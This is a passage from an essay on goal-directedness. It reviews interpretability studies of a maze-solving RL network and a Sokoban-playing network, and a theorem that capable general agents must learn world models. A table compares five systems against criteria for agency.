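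In 2023 Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and colleagues studied a network that had learned by reinforcement to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. They found eleven channels in the network, each a map-like sheet of units, that tracked the position of the cheese. They could often send the mouse to a different place by adding activity at the corresponding point on one of these maps, although their control was only partial.

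This resembles the experiment in which Mussells Pires and colleagues used a laser to set a fly's goal heading. The network's connections stayed fixed and it had no separate goal input, but researchers could still redirect it by editing one internal signal. But the evidence for a goal is weaker than in the fly. The fly's FC2 neurons kept signalling the same direction when its perceived heading changed, whereas the network's channels track cheese that is visible in the maze. Editing them may change what the network perceives, not its goal. The pull toward the corner also suggests that the network had more than one goal, or a goal and a habit.

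Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player cannot pull a box back, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible. The network had learned by a model-free method, without being given a planning procedure. Bush and colleagues trained simple decoders on the network's activity. For each square of the board, the decoders predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it, and these predictions together formed a route.

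The network developed the route over several rounds of internal computation, extending it forward from the boxes and backward from their targets. Extra rounds before the first move improved its play. When the researchers wrote a different route into the network's activity, the player often followed it, so the network was using this information to choose its moves. This is good evidence that model-free training can produce something like planning. "Model-free" describes how a system learns and does not determine what the trained network does before it acts. For Tomasello's purposes, the remaining question is whether the network weighs complete alternatives against each other or improves a single route until it works.

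In 2025 Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved that any system able to achieve a sufficiently wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its surroundings, in the sense that someone could recover the model from its choices. The proof assumes that the system can observe the whole state of its surroundings and get from any state to any other, and that there is a limit on how far its success rate falls below the best possible one.

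In the proof, the system chooses between pairs of goals. Suppose a mouse slips on 30 per cent of its steps, and an experimenter lets it choose between two goals for its next ten steps, "slip at most twice" and "slip more than twice". The chance of more than two slips is about 62 per cent, so a mouse that chooses well will pick that goal. If the limit is raised to three slips, the chance of staying within it is about 65 per cent, so the mouse should switch to "slip at most three times". The switching point shows that the mouse acts as if it slips on about three steps in ten. Goals with more steps give a more precise estimate, but goals only one step ahead need not reveal a model at all.

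The theorem does not apply to the corridor table, which has one goal, or to the rule u = −0.618(x − g), whose goals are all of one simple kind. It also does not show how a system uses its information, because an observer might recover a model from a system that never uses it as one. But it connects the loose and strict senses of goal pursuit. A system that pursues many complicated goals well must have information about what its actions do, even if a lizard with a few inherited goals needs very little.

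The table applies the main criteria to five systems. The fixed controller uses u = −0.618x, which an engineer derived, and the frozen network is the maze solver. The goal-conditioned policy has learned u = −0.618(x − g) and no longer changes. The planner is still learning, and it stores the contents of each corridor cell separately from how good those contents are.

| Criterion | Fixed controller | Learning Q-table | Frozen network | Goal-conditioned policy | Model-based planner |
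|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects disturbances by feedback | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has an explicit goal | No | No | Possibly: the cheese channels | Yes: g | Yes: stored values of outcomes |
| Learned its outputs for their later effects (Butlin) | No | Yes | Yes, through its history | Yes, through its history | Yes |
| Adapts if its actions have new effects (Kenton) | No | Yes, slowly | No, unless its training counts as part of it | No, unless its training counts as part of it | Yes, once it updates its model |
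| Avoids a devalued outcome without new practice | No | No | No | Only if something changes g | Yes |
| Has norms that arise from maintaining itself (Barandiaran) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Attends flexibly to relevant situations (Tomasello) | No | No | Partly: it finds its way in new mazes | No | No: it knows only the corridor |
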